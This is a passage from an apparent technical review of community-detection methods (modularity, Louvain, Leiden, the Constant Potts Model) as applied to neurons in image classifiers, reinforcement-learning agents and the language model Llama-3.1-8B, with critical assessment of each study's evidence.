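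The chance term in modularity assumes that two well-connected nodes are more likely to be linked by chance than two poorly connected ones. This makes sense for friendships or cables but not for correlations, because the expected correlation between two independent neurons is zero however strongly each correlates with others. *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013) shows that modularity results depend heavily on the chance term, and redefines it for correlations. Gross and Spieker use correlations as edges but keep the standard chance term, so a high modularity score on their graphs may not be evidence of communities.

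### How the Louvain and Leiden algorithms work

Finding the division with the highest modularity is too slow for large graphs, because the number of possible divisions grows explosively. Researchers therefore use shortcuts. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, proposed the most famous one, now known as the Louvain algorithm:

1. Put every node in a community of its own.
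2. Go through the nodes one at a time. Move each to the neighbouring community that raises modularity most, or leave it where it is if no move helps. Keep going round until no single move helps.
3. Shrink each community to a single node. Add up the edges between two communities to make one edge, and turn the edges inside a community into a loop.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller graph until modularity stops rising.

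A node at one end of the edge connecting the two triangles would at first raise modularity by 0.082 if it joined a neighbour in its own triangle, but by only 0.051 if it joined the node at the other end of the edge, so it joins its neighbour. Once each triangle has become a community, the algorithm shrinks each one to a single node. Merging these two nodes would lower modularity from 0.357 to 0, so the algorithm stops.

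The Louvain algorithm divided a graph of 118 million web pages into communities in 152 minutes. In a retrospective, Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) describe it as one of the most popular methods for finding communities. Its result can depend on the order in which it visits the nodes.

Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a more serious defect, which is that Louvain can produce disconnected communities. This can happen when step 2 moves a node that was the only link between two halves of a community. Moving any single remaining node may not improve the score, so both halves stay in the community with no path between them inside it. Step 3 then shrinks them to one node, and the algorithm can no longer separate them. In their experiments, up to 25% of Louvain communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Rerunning Louvain from its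 own result raised the score but made this problem worse.

Their alternative, the Leiden algorithm, adds a refinement between steps 2 and 3. Within each community, it starts again from single nodes and merges only those that are well connected to the community. It picks each merger at random from those that raise the score, favoring larger gains. This may split a community into several parts. Leiden then shrinks each part, rather than the whole community, to a single node, so a part can still leave the community in a later round.

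Traag and colleagues proved that every Leiden community is connected. They also proved that running the algorithm repeatedly eventually produces a division in which moving any subset of a community elsewhere would not raise the score. Leiden is faster, too, because it revisits only nodes whose neighbours have moved.

For neurons, the improvement removes one source of false concepts. With Louvain, two unrelated sets of neurons could end up in the same community just because they were once linked by a neuron that has since moved to another community. But the guarantees apply only to a given graph and score, so they cannot correct edges that reflect a quirk of the data or a score that rewards the wrong groups.

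### Communities in random graphs

Newman and Girvan pointed out that their algorithms always divide a network into communities, even when the network is random. They hoped to use modularity to identify these meaningless divisions, and reported that networks with strong communities typically have a modularity between about 0.3 and 0.7.

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed that the modularity of random graphs can reach the same range. Their example graphs have 200 nodes and a 2% chance of an edge between each pair, so the average node has about four edges. If the nodes are divided at random into seven equal groups, each group contains about 8 edges. But there are so many possible divisions that some typically have about 36 edges in each group. In such a division, about 63% of all edges lie inside groups, compared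 with the 14% expected by chance, and modularity is about 0.5.

The effect is stronger in sparse graphs. By Guimerà and colleagues' approximate formula, chance modularity falls to about 0.2 if the average node has sixteen edges instead of four. Raising the threshold for dropping weak correlations from a co-activation graph can therefore increase modularity even if the remaining edges are random, because fewer edges remain.

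Guimerà and colleagues conclude that researchers must always compare a graph's modularity with that of a random graph. For a co-activation graph, one can shuffle each neuron's activations across the inputs, independently of the other neurons, then rebuild the graph and run the same algorithm. This preserves how often and how strongly each neuron is active but removes any tendency for neurons to be active on the same inputs. If the real graph's modularity is not clearly higher than that of many shuffled graphs, there is no reason to believe its communities are real.

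A real graph that passes this test may still have no natural communities. Guimerà and colleagues also studied graphs in which each node has edges only to its immediate neighbours. A ring of 100 such nodes, cut into ten stretches of ten, has a modularity of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Shifting every cut by one node gives the same score, so the boundaries are arbitrary. Neurons might form such a ring if each responds to a slightly different angle of a line, with neighbouring angles activating similar neurons. An algorithm would divide them into communities, and comparison with a shuffled baseline would not reveal the mistake, because the edges are far from random.

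Shilov and colleagues instead swap neurons between communities within each layer, which preserves the size of every community and the layers it spans. They then run the same ablation tests on the scrambled communities. The real communities accounted for more than three times as many inputs as the scrambled ones. Shuffling activations tests whether the graph has any structure, but swapping neurons is more useful for deciding whether a community does anything in the network, because it tests whether it matters which neurons are in which group.

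### Small communities that disappear

Even in a graph with obvious communities, the wrong division can have the highest modularity. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) shows this with a ring of 30 cliques, which are groups in which every node has an edge to every other. Each clique has five nodes, and a single edge connects it to the next clique. A clique of five nodes has 10 edges, so the graph has 300 edges inside cliques and 30 between them.

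The obvious communities are the 30 cliques, but modularity is higher if one merges neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs:

| Division | Share of edges inside communities | Share expected by chance | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 single cliques | 300/330 = 0.909 | 30 × (22/660)² = 0.033 | 0.876 |
| 15 pairs of cliques | 315/330 = 0.955 | 15 × (44/660)² = 0.067 | 0.888 |

Merging two neighbouring cliques raises the score because they are joined by more edges than expected under the benchmark. Each clique has a total degree of 22, so the expected number of edges between two cliques is 22 × 22/660, or about 0.73, while neighbouring cliques are joined by one edge.

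In a ring of 20 cliques, the expected number would be 1.1, and the cliques would stay apart. The two rings differ only in how many cliques they contain. Similarly, two groups of neurons that are separate communities in a graph of one layer could merge when the researcher adds more layers, even though the groups themselves have not changed. Fortunato and Barthélemy conclude that one cannot tell from modularity alone whether a community is a single unit or a cluster of smaller ones, and recommend looking inside each community.

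Louvain offers some protection because it works in rounds. On this ring, Blondel and colleagues found that the first round returned the 30 cliques and the second merged them into pairs. They suggest the intermediate divisions may be meaningful too.

Another response is to multiply the chance term of modularity by a number γ, the resolution parameter. Ordinary modularity has γ = 1. Higher values penalize large communities more, and any value above about 1.36 keeps the 30 cliques separate. But real communities vary in size, and Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, showed that a single value may not suit all of them, because low values merge small communities and high values split large ones. One of their example graphs has two cliques of 13 nodes each and one large group whose nodes have an average of 100 random edges each. Once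 the large group has more than about 230 nodes, no value of γ avoids both errors.

Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues add in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* that no principle determines the right value in advance. A researcher who tries many values and reports the one that gives the most readable communities is therefore choosing the result.

### The Constant Potts Model

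Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, removed the random benchmark altogether. Their Constant Potts Model takes the total edge weight inside each community and subtracts the resolution parameter times the number of node pairs:

score = Σ [ e − γ × n(n − 1)/2 ],

where e is the edge weight inside a community and n is its number of nodes. Every pair of nodes in a community costs γ, and an edge between them earns its weight.

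For the ring of cliques with γ = 0.5, a single clique has 10 edges and 10 pairs of nodes, so it scores 10 − 5 = 5, and all 30 together score 150. Two merged cliques have 21 edges and 45 pairs of nodes, so they score 21 − 22.5 = −1.5. The 15 merged communities score −22.5 in total, so the cliques stay separate. Merging two neighbours adds one edge and 25 pairs of nodes, so it raises the score only if γ is below 1/25, or 0.04. This threshold is the same whether the ring has 30 cliques or 3,000.

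In general, if one analyses some of the communities from the best division separately, the same division remains the best. Adding unrelated neurons to the graph therefore no longer changes which groups belong together, as it can with modularity.

The resolution parameter, γ, is also a threshold for density, the average edge weight per pair of nodes. Density should be above γ within communities and below γ between them. If the edge weights are z-scores, γ is on the same scale, and suitable values can be large. Shilov and colleagues, whose graph comes from ten million inputs, use values from 32 to 1,024. Since z-scores grow with the number of inputs, these values would not suit a smaller dataset.

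Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the same density requirement applies to the whole graph. Suppose ten neurons have edges between 20 of their 45 pairs. With γ = 0.5, the group scores 20 − 22.5 = −2.5, which is worse than the zero it would score as ten separate neurons. The algorithm would break it up, even if it were the only community in that part of the graph. Loosely and tightly connected concepts may therefore need different thresholds.

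Shilov and colleagues run the Leiden algorithm on the Constant Potts Model at several resolutions and pool all the communities it returns. They found some communities only at particular resolutions. Pooling avoids an arbitrary choice of resolution, but it also produces many more candidates, some of which will look good by chance. Pooling is safe only if the researcher tests the candidates on new inputs and runs the same tests on a shuffled baseline.

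### Many divisions with almost the same score

Even if the score and its settings suit the graph perfectly, a great many divisions may be nearly as good as the best one. In *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) considered a graph with k equally dense groups and few edges between them. Merging two groups lowers modularity by at most 2/k², which is only 0.005 for 20 groups. There are at least 2^(k−1) ways to combine neighbouring groups, or 524,288 for 20 groups, and many of these score close to the maximum.

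More groups make the problem worse, because each merger lowers the score by less and there are more ways to merge. The best division can therefore be harder to identify in a graph with clearer community structure. In three networks of chemical reactions in cells, Good and colleagues found that high-scoring divisions could differ in which nodes they placed in the largest communities. They advise caution in interpreting any single division.

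The usual remedy is to combine many runs. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2012), in *Consensus clustering in complex networks*, developed a procedure for doing this on graphs. One runs the algorithm, say, 100 times and records for each pair of nodes the share of runs that put them in the same community. The shares that reach a chosen threshold become the edge weights of a new graph. One then repeats the procedure on the new graph until all the runs agree. Lancichinetti and Fortunato found that this made the results more stable and more accurate.

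A consensus of only a few runs may be quite unstable. *Quality, Stability, and Selection* (2026) repeated the entire procedure eight times with the OSLOM algorithm, on a network of trust between users of a website, and measured how well the eight results agreed, where 1 means they were identical. As the number of runs increased, agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.93 with a threshold of 0.7, and from 0.64 to 0.86 with a threshold of 0.5. The experiment went up to 1,024 runs and did not establish where the gains stop.

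*Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) notes that when a network can be divided well in several ways, some nodes may have no clear community. If a neuron joins one group in 55 runs of the algorithm and another in 45, reporting it only as a member of the first would hide this uncertainty.

Repeated runs on the same graph only average out the algorithm's randomness and cannot show whether the graph would look different with other inputs. Testing this requires drawing a new sample of inputs, recomputing the edges and checking whether the same neurons still group together. As with the chest X-ray neuron, a correlation present in all the available data would also persist in the new sample.

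### No single correct division

Better algorithms may not solve this problem. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) proved in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that a graph alone does not determine its true communities, because different processes with different communities can produce exactly the same graph.

A karate club of 34 members split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers often test community-finding algorithms by whether they recover these factions from a graph of who associated with whom. But under a common statistical model, dividing the club into leaders and followers fits the graph better than the factions do. Both divisions are reasonable and describe different aspects of the club. Likewise, a graph of neurons could have one good division by the objects in a picture and another by its colours.

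Peel and colleagues also proved a "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that every algorithm is equally accurate when averaged over all possible community-finding problems. McCarthy, Chen and Ebner (2019) found that the original proof held only approximately, with an error that shrinks toward zero as graphs get larger, and gave an exact version in *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection*.

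The theorem averages over every conceivable problem, and most of these look nothing like a trained network. Peel and colleagues stress that one algorithm can still be better than another on a restricted class of graphs. However, success on social networks or artificial benchmarks does not show that an algorithm suits neurons. One would have to test it on neural networks whose groups are already known, for example because someone built them in.

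The result also matters when checking communities against names, which means labelling each neuron by one of the naming methods and seeing whether neurons with related labels fall into the same community. A match suggests that the labels have something to do with how the neurons interact. A mismatch is much harder to interpret, because Peel and colleagues list four possible explanations: the labels may be irrelevant to the graph, the labels and the communities may capture different aspects of it, the graph may have no communities, or the algorithm may have failed. Judging an algorithm by its agreement with human labels would also favour the concepts people already have, when part of the reason to look for communities is to find new ones.

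### Neurons in more than one community

Modularity, Louvain and Leiden in their standard forms put every neuron in exactly one community. This is convenient but hard to justify, because a neuron that responds to vertical rails could help to recognise both cradles and fire escapes. If it can join only one community, the other will be incomplete, and ablating the incomplete community may have little effect even though the network uses the complete one.

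Mostafa and Mondal describe versions of modularity that allow communities to overlap. In one version, a neuron belongs to each of its communities in proportion to the total weight of its edges there. If its edges to one community add up to 3 and its edges to another add up to 1, it belongs 75% to the first and 25% to the second, and its contribution to modularity is divided accordingly. The formula only scores overlapping communities, so one still needs an algorithm to generate them.

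Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that forcing each neuron into one community can separate neurons that work together. Pooling several resolutions helps a little, because a neuron can be in one group at a low resolution and a different one at a high resolution. But if two groups of similar density share a neuron, each run still assigns it to only one of them.

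## What have communities in image classifiers and other small networks turned out to track?

Communities in these networks mostly track the categories the network was trained to output. In small image classifiers, hidden neurons often fall into a community with one class, or with several classes that look alike, such as shirts and coats. Some researchers have also linked groups of neurons to something smaller than a class, such as a curve or a flower petal, but usually by looking at examples rather than by running a separate test.

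### From a co-activation graph to the label "vehicles"

Horta, Tiddi and colleagues built co-activation graphs of three image classifiers in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis* (2021). One classifier sorted handwritten digits and another sorted clothes and shoes. The third, a much deeper network called MobileNetV2, sorted small photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 dataset with 94% accuracy. The graphs also included the output neurons, one for each class, so a community could contain a neuron already labelled with a class name.

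One community in MobileNetV2 shows how they got from the graph to a label:

1. They recorded every neuron's activation on each image, using the average of the activation map for convolutional filters.
2. For every pair of neurons, they computed Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. If one neuron's activations on three images are 0.1, 0.4 and 3, and another's are 2, 5 and 6, the correlation is 1 because both rise in the same order.
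3. They dropped every edge below 0.3. Of about eight million possible edges between the 4,012 nodes, 184,144 remained.
4. They ran the Louvain algorithm ten times and got the same three communities each time.
5. They looked at which output neurons each community contained. One had airplane, ship, truck and automobile, and no others, so its obvious label is "vehicles".

This match is unlikely to be luck. A random split of ten classes into groups of four, three and three would put the four vehicles together once in 210 times. The graph's modularity was 0.489, whereas Guimerà and colleagues' formula gives about 0.08 for a random graph with this many nodes and edges. But Horta and colleagues did not compare their graph with one built from shuffled activations, which would have been a fairer baseline.

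In a doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis* (2023), Horta also gives the communities for the digits:

| Network | First community | Second community | Third community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes and shoes | T-shirt/top, pullover, coat, shirt | Trouser, dress | Sandal, sneaker, bag, ankle boot |
| Animals and vehicles | Deer, dog, horse | Frog, bird, cat | Airplane, ship, truck, automobile |
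| Digits | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 3 |

The clothing communities make sense, except that the bag is grouped with the shoes. The digit communities have no clear meaning, although their modularity was also above 0.4, so high modularity doesn't guarantee that people will recognise what a community has in common. Even when they do, classes with similar meanings also tend to look alike. Pullovers and coats have nearly the same outline, so the first clothing community could reflect that shape as easily as the idea of an upper-body garment.

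When Horta and colleagues raised the resolution setting from 1.0 to 1.2, the two animal communities merged. (In their software, higher values give larger communities, the reverse of the γ described earlier.) They take the merger as a sign of a hierarchy in which both groups belong under "animal". The reported modularity was 0.489 both before and after, so neither division scores better. Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues later took up the idea that image classifiers learn such taxonomies, and the problem of evaluating them accurately, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*.

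The label "vehicles" is based only on the output classes. The hidden neurons in that community might respond to wheels, metal surfaces, or the roads and sky behind the vehicles. Horta and colleagues expected neurons that detect animal parts to be in the animal communities, but left this for future work. They also suggested testing whether a community matters to its own classes by removing the central neurons of the shoe community and checking whether accuracy falls more for sandals than for coats, but they did not run this test.

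They did remove central neurons from each network as a whole, one at a time, measuring its accuracy as they went. In all three networks, accuracy fell sharply when they started with the neurons that had the highest PageRank, and stayed high for longer when they started with the lowest. Ranking neurons by the total weight of their edges was less reliable, and in the clothing network it gave the opposite result. The experiment is evidence that PageRank can pick out important neurons, but it does not show what those neurons represent.

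Horta's thesis also tests the link between neurons and classes more directly. For each class, Horta artificially activated the neurons in the first fully connected layer that correlated most strongly with that class's output. With seven neurons per class, the clothing network gave the intended answer for all ten classes, and the digit network did so 80% of the time. The correlations evidently identify neurons that can drive a class. But Horta chose these neurons by their correlation with a single output, so the result would have been the same if the graph had no communities.

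Horta also compared the overlap between classes with the network's mistakes. If 30 neurons have edges to "shirt", 40 to "coat", and 20 to both, the two classes share 20 of 50 neurons, an overlap of 0.4. The network confused pairs more often when they had more overlap, with a correlation of 0.50 for digits and 0.66 for clothes. Weil, Horta and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models*, also found a positive correlation in two text classifiers, one based on the language model BERT.

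Horta suggests that the shared neurons may cause the mistakes, but there is a simpler explanation. If a network gives high scores to both "shirt" and "coat" on the same images, the two output neurons will correlate with many of the same hidden neurons, and the network will often confuse the two classes. Shared neurons and mistakes would therefore be correlated whether or not the neurons cause the mistakes.

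### Communities during training

If communities reflect what a network has learned, they should become clearer as it learns. Mostafa and Mondal tested this on fully connected networks that classified digits, clothes, CIFAR-10 photographs and crop plants. They saved each network at 20 points during training. At each point, they treated the 50 neurons with the highest average activation for each class as that class's group.

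The groups became more distinct. In the first layer of the digit network, the number of neurons that belonged to only one digit's group rose from 110 to 156. For the digit 0 it rose from 20 to 30, and for the digit 1 from 11 to 23. But the separation was far from complete. The digits 4 and 9, which look alike, started with 28 neurons that belonged to both their groups and no others, and still had 24 at the end.

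Mostafa and Mondal then scored the class groups with the versions of modularity that allow overlap. In the second layer, the weighted version correlated with training accuracy at 0.77 for digits and 0.78 for clothes. For the CIFAR-10 network, which reached only 46% accuracy, the correlation was at least 0.7 in four of six layers but 0.02 in the last.

As a control, they trained networks on digits and clothes with randomised labels. The correlations were mostly weaker, but in the second layer of the randomised digit network the correlation was 0.48, higher than the 0.36 in the first layer of the normal one. The control is also hard to interpret because the randomised networks never got beyond about 12% accuracy, when guessing would give about 10%, and a correlation with a number that barely changes means little. In the normal networks, accuracy tends to rise throughout training, so anything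 else that rises steadily will correlate with it.

Their other measure, entropy, does not use a graph. For each neuron, they sorted its non-zero activations into bins of equal width and calculated

E = −Σ h log h,

where h is the share of activations in each bin. If a neuron's activations are spread evenly over ten bins, E is 2.30 (with natural logarithms). If they are split evenly between two bins, it is 0.69, and if they all fall in one bin, it is zero. Total entropy fell as accuracy rose, with correlations from −0.87 to −0.95 in the four normal networks. In the randomised networks the correlations were positive, at 0.22 and 0.57.

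Mostafa and Mondal interpret low entropy as a sign that a neuron has specialised in one or a few classes, but the entropy formula does not include the classes. A neuron that gave the same positive activation for every image would have zero entropy and be useless for telling classes apart. The modularity result does depend on the class labels, so it does not show that an algorithm would have found the groups without them.

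### InnerSightNet

In *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community*, Lan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) present InnerSightNet, a three-phase method that groups neurons with similar connections to the layers before and after. It uses these connections because neurons within a layer have no weights between them.

The first phase, "neuronization", turns the network into a graph. In fully connected layers, the weights serve as edges. Convolutional filters have no single weight between them, so Lan and colleagues compare the activation maps of filters in neighbouring layers by KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution differs from another. As printed, their formula gives two filters with identical maps an edge of zero, which is odd for something they call a correlation. The grouping may still work, because it only requires similar filters to have similar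 patterns of edges.

The second phase, "aggregation", reduces each edge to present or absent, with positive and negative edges kept separate. Each community has a probability of being connected to each neuron in the neighbouring layers. Suppose a neuron is connected to the first two of three neurons but not the third. If community A's probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the likelihood of this pattern under A is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.648. If community B's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the likelihood under B is 0.2 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.018. If the two communities are equally large, the neuron belongs to A with a probability of 0.648/0.666, or about 97%. The algorithm then updates each community's connection probabilities to fit its likely members, and repeats both steps.

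In the third phase, evaluation, Lan and colleagues try 1 to 20 communities per layer. They choose the number with the best combined score for how similarly a community's members respond to input changes, how consistent their outputs are, and how well the communities separate, as measured by a variant of modularity.

Then, for each community, they switch off all its neurons and record the loss of accuracy for each class. They also blank out small patches of the input and measure how much the community's activations change, to map the regions it depends on.

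InnerSightNet found 14, 15 and 10 communities in the three hidden layers of a digit classifier. Switching off one community in the first layer reduced accuracy on the digit 3 by 33 percentage points, and on 1 and 2 by 5 to 6 points. Another community in that layer mattered most for 5, 6, 8 and 3, and its sensitivity map was strongest at the lower right. Lan and colleagues conclude that it may detect the curve these digits share there.

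The experiment shows which digits a community affects, but the label "curve" was chosen by looking at the results. With 39 communities and ten digits, there are 390 drops in accuracy to choose from, and one can usually think of a shape that the affected digits share. Lan and colleagues say that a community in the second layer captures vertical line segments because it matters for 1, 2 and 3. But a 3 has no vertical line, so they appeal to an "implicit connection" between its upper and lower arcs. A fairer test would be to draw new shapes with and without the proposed feature and check whether the community responds as expected from its label.

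Maps of sensitive regions can also leave it unclear what a community detects. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018) studies a small network trained on ten kinds of diagram and reports a community that depended on pixels at the centre of the image. Two of the classes related to that community, "Cross" and "Ribbon", have an X at the centre, but a third, "Face", is blank there. The community might therefore detect either a pattern at the centre or the absence of one.

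Lan and colleagues also trained a network to tell cats from dogs. They used the maps to judge which communities responded to relevant parts of the image, then tested that judgment by ablation. In the second layer, switching off the two communities they considered important, 17 of the 64 filters, reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 69.9%. Switching off the other 47 filters made no difference. The grouping therefore separated filters that mattered from filters that did not, and group size cannot explain the result, because the harmless group was larger.

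They call the unimportant communities "noise", partly because accuracy rose to 98.8% when they switched off one in the third layer. But the test set had 1,000 images, so that is only one more correct answer. When they switched off the "noise" communities in all three layers together, leaving 70 of 224 filters, accuracy fell to 93.6%. The network can apparently do without these filters in one layer, but not in all three at once. Three rival methods gave similar results, keeping between 75 and 105 filters and reaching 93.4% to 94.2% accuracy.

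### NeurFlow

Grouping neurons by what they respond to would make it easier to look for concepts smaller than a class. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) does this for one class at a time. It cuts images that the network assigns to the class into about 2,500 overlapping patches of three sizes, and defines a neuron's concept as the 50 patches that activate that neuron most.

Cao and colleagues start from the output neuron for the class and work backwards through the layers. For each target neuron, they look for a few neurons in the previous layer whose removal would most change its top 50 patches. The score for a removal is the fraction of the original 50 patches that remain, so it is 0.4 if 20 remain, and a lower score means that the removed neurons were more important. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimate each neuron's influence with integrated gradients,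 which add up its effect on the target in small steps as its activation rises from zero. Unlike Shilov and colleagues' formula, this method does not assume a constant rate of change. They call the neurons with the most influence, usually 16 per target, "core concept neurons".

Cao and colleagues then cluster each core neuron's top patches by the activations they produce, with perhaps petals in one cluster and leaves in another. They group neurons that have a cluster in common. A neuron with two kinds of patch can therefore belong to two groups, which Louvain and Leiden don't allow. To link groups in neighbouring layers, they add up the influence of one group's neurons on the other's. The result is a tree that leads from simple visual patterns to the class.

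Tests of the core neurons used two image classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, and 50 random classes. At one late layer of GoogLeNet, switching off the core neurons brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones. The influence scores also predicted how much removing neurons would change the target's top patches. For single neurons, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer tested, but it was weaker for larger sets.

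These results support NeurFlow's choice of core neurons, but not the way it groups them. A random division of the same neurons would have passed the same accuracy tests. A more informative test would swap core neurons between groups and repeat the experiments on each group, much as Shilov and colleagues did with their communities.

Cao and colleagues come closer to testing a group in their study of the class "bee". Kim and colleagues noticed that captions of images ResNet50 classified as bees often mentioned flower petals, and suspected that the network relied on them. NeurFlow found groups of neurons in a late layer that seemed to represent pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Many images wrongly classified as bees scored highly for petals and green backgrounds. When Cao and colleagues switched off either the petal group or the background group, the network no longer predicted "bee",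 whereas switching off random neurons barely changed its prediction.

A group's score is the geometric mean of its neurons' activations, each divided by that neuron's maximum. If three neurons are at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01 of their maximum, the score is the cube root of 0.0072, or 0.19, while an ordinary average would be 0.57. The score is high only when the whole group is active, as with the four skyscraper neurons.

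The ablation shows that the "bee" answers depended on these groups. To check that the groups represent petals and green backgrounds, Cao and colleagues switched off each group and looked at the images whose "bee" score fell most. These images showed the expected features. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the layer is the last block before the output, where the class score is roughly a weighted sum of the activations. Switching off a group will therefore reduce the score most on images that activate it strongly, and Cao and colleagues had named the group after such images. Removing only the petals from the photographs would be a more independent test.

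They also had GPT-4o, a model that handles images and text, label the groups. They prompted it to describe features the patches share and allowed it to ignore outliers. If a group responds to two unrelated things, one of them much less often, its label may well leave out the rarer one. The patches also come from a single class, so a group that looks like "petals" among bee images could respond to something else in photographs of kitchens.

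### Networks that choose actions

Gross and Spieker studied a network that controls a simulated taxi, which has to deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. The network has no image classes to compare its communities with, so they used sets of states selected by a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach and calculates exactly whether a stated property holds. They built one co-activation graph from the 12 states relevant to completing one job with certainty, and another from the 206 states relevant to completing two.

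Modularity was 0.29 for one job and 0.25 for two, and the communities overlapped by about 97%. Gross and Spieker also split the 206 states into 22 critical ones and 184 others. They counted a state as critical if the network's scores for its best and worst actions differed by at least 100. The communities for these two groups overlapped by about 93%. For two properties of a simulated cleaning robot, the overlap was 95%.

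Gross and Spieker infer that the same parts of the network handle both situations in each pair. If so, there is little sign of a community for "critical state" or "second passenger". The taxi comparison is also less informative than it seems, because the states on the way to a second delivery probably include those on the way to the first. And with only 12 states, two unrelated neurons will have a correlation above 0.3 or below -0.3 about a third of the time.

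Their only causal test concerned the network's inputs. For the two-job task, PageRank ranked the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs highest. When they cut the connections from those inputs, the probability of completing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, as expected if the taxi chose among four destinations at random. They did not report cutting low-ranked inputs for comparison, and the taxi could hardly do without the destination anyway. They neither named the communities nor switched any off, so what the communities represent, if anything, remains unknown.

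## What do communities of neurons do in a language model?

Most communities that researchers have found in language models help choose the next word. They finish a common phrase, lower the probability of an overused word, or keep the grammar right. A smaller number make words about a topic, such as football, more likely, or take part in a calculation.

A language model reads a text, called a prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Each of its layers has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Meta's downloadable model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or about 459,000 in all.

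### A search through ten million prompts

In November 2026, Shilov and colleagues searched this model for communities without deciding in advance what they should do:

1. They took ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they kept the five MLP neurons in each of the first 30 layers that had the most influence on the model's top prediction.
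2. They linked neurons that were selected together unusually often, with a z-score of at least 8.
3. They ran the Leiden algorithm with the Constant Potts Model at six resolutions, pooled the results and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which were among the most influential for more than 20% of prompts.
4. They tested the communities on new prompts by switching neurons off and measuring how far the model's predictions changed.

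The measure of change is KL divergence,

D = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is a token's original probability and q is its probability after the ablation. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If an ablation changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.12 (with natural logarithms). If it changes them to 0.3 and 0.7, so that the other token becomes the favourite, the divergence is 0.79.

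A community passes on a prompt if it meets three conditions in the same set of layers:

| Test | MLP neurons switched off in those layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The last test is there because some layers barely affect a given prediction. In such a layer, keeping any handful of neurons would preserve the prediction, so passing the sufficiency test would not show that those particular neurons matter.

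### Six neurons that follow "an"

One community makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Switching off the community changes the top prediction to "crucial", with a probability of 0.33.

The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of them ended in "an". This shows that the community is specific to "an", but not that the model usually depends on it there. Shilov and colleagues therefore drew another 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. They tested six of its neurons, one in each of six layers between layer 2 and layer 14:

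| MLP neurons switched off in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The six layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, and on most of these prompts ten of them were enough to preserve the prediction. Switching off six neurons chosen at random had almost no effect. Removing only the six-neuron community harmed the prediction more than removing nearly all the neurons in these layers, so the other neurons apparently make the prediction worse when the community is missing. The main exceptions were set expressions such as "to give you an example", where the rest of the phrase probably determines the next word.

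To see how each of the six neurons contributes, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of them on 100 prompts where the community had passed. For each subset, they kept its neurons and the always-on neurons and switched off the other MLP neurons in the six layers. The mean divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons kept and 4.56 with none. Keeping just one of the six, in layer 14, reduced the divergence to 0.68, and adding one from layer 5 reduced it to 0.07.

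Although that makes the layer 14 neuron look essential, removing it or any other single neuron from the full six made almost no difference. Removing the neurons in layers 14 and 5 together raised the divergence to 0.65, and also removing the one in layer 12 raised it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". A researcher who removed the neurons one at a time could easily conclude that none of them matters.

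Another community, of seven neurons in four later layers, copies names from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model predicts "Delta" as the next token with near certainty, but without the community it predicts "location". Removing one critical neuron from the seven raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, although the other six were still active. Membership of a community is therefore a poor guide to how much an individual neuron contributes.

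### How much the communities explain

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. On 8.7%, a single community passed in four or more layers, and on 3.3%, one did so in twelve or more. Many of the successful communities are small, and those with at most 16 neurons alone covered 6.7% of prompts.

The communities only partly explain the prompts that Shilov and colleagues call "explained". When a community passes in one layer, the other 31 layers still run as usual, and so do all the attention and all the neurons at earlier positions in the text. Even when a community passes in twelve layers, the other twenty are intact. The tests show that the community can stand in for the rest of its layer's neurons at the last position, but not that it could produce the prediction without the rest of the model.

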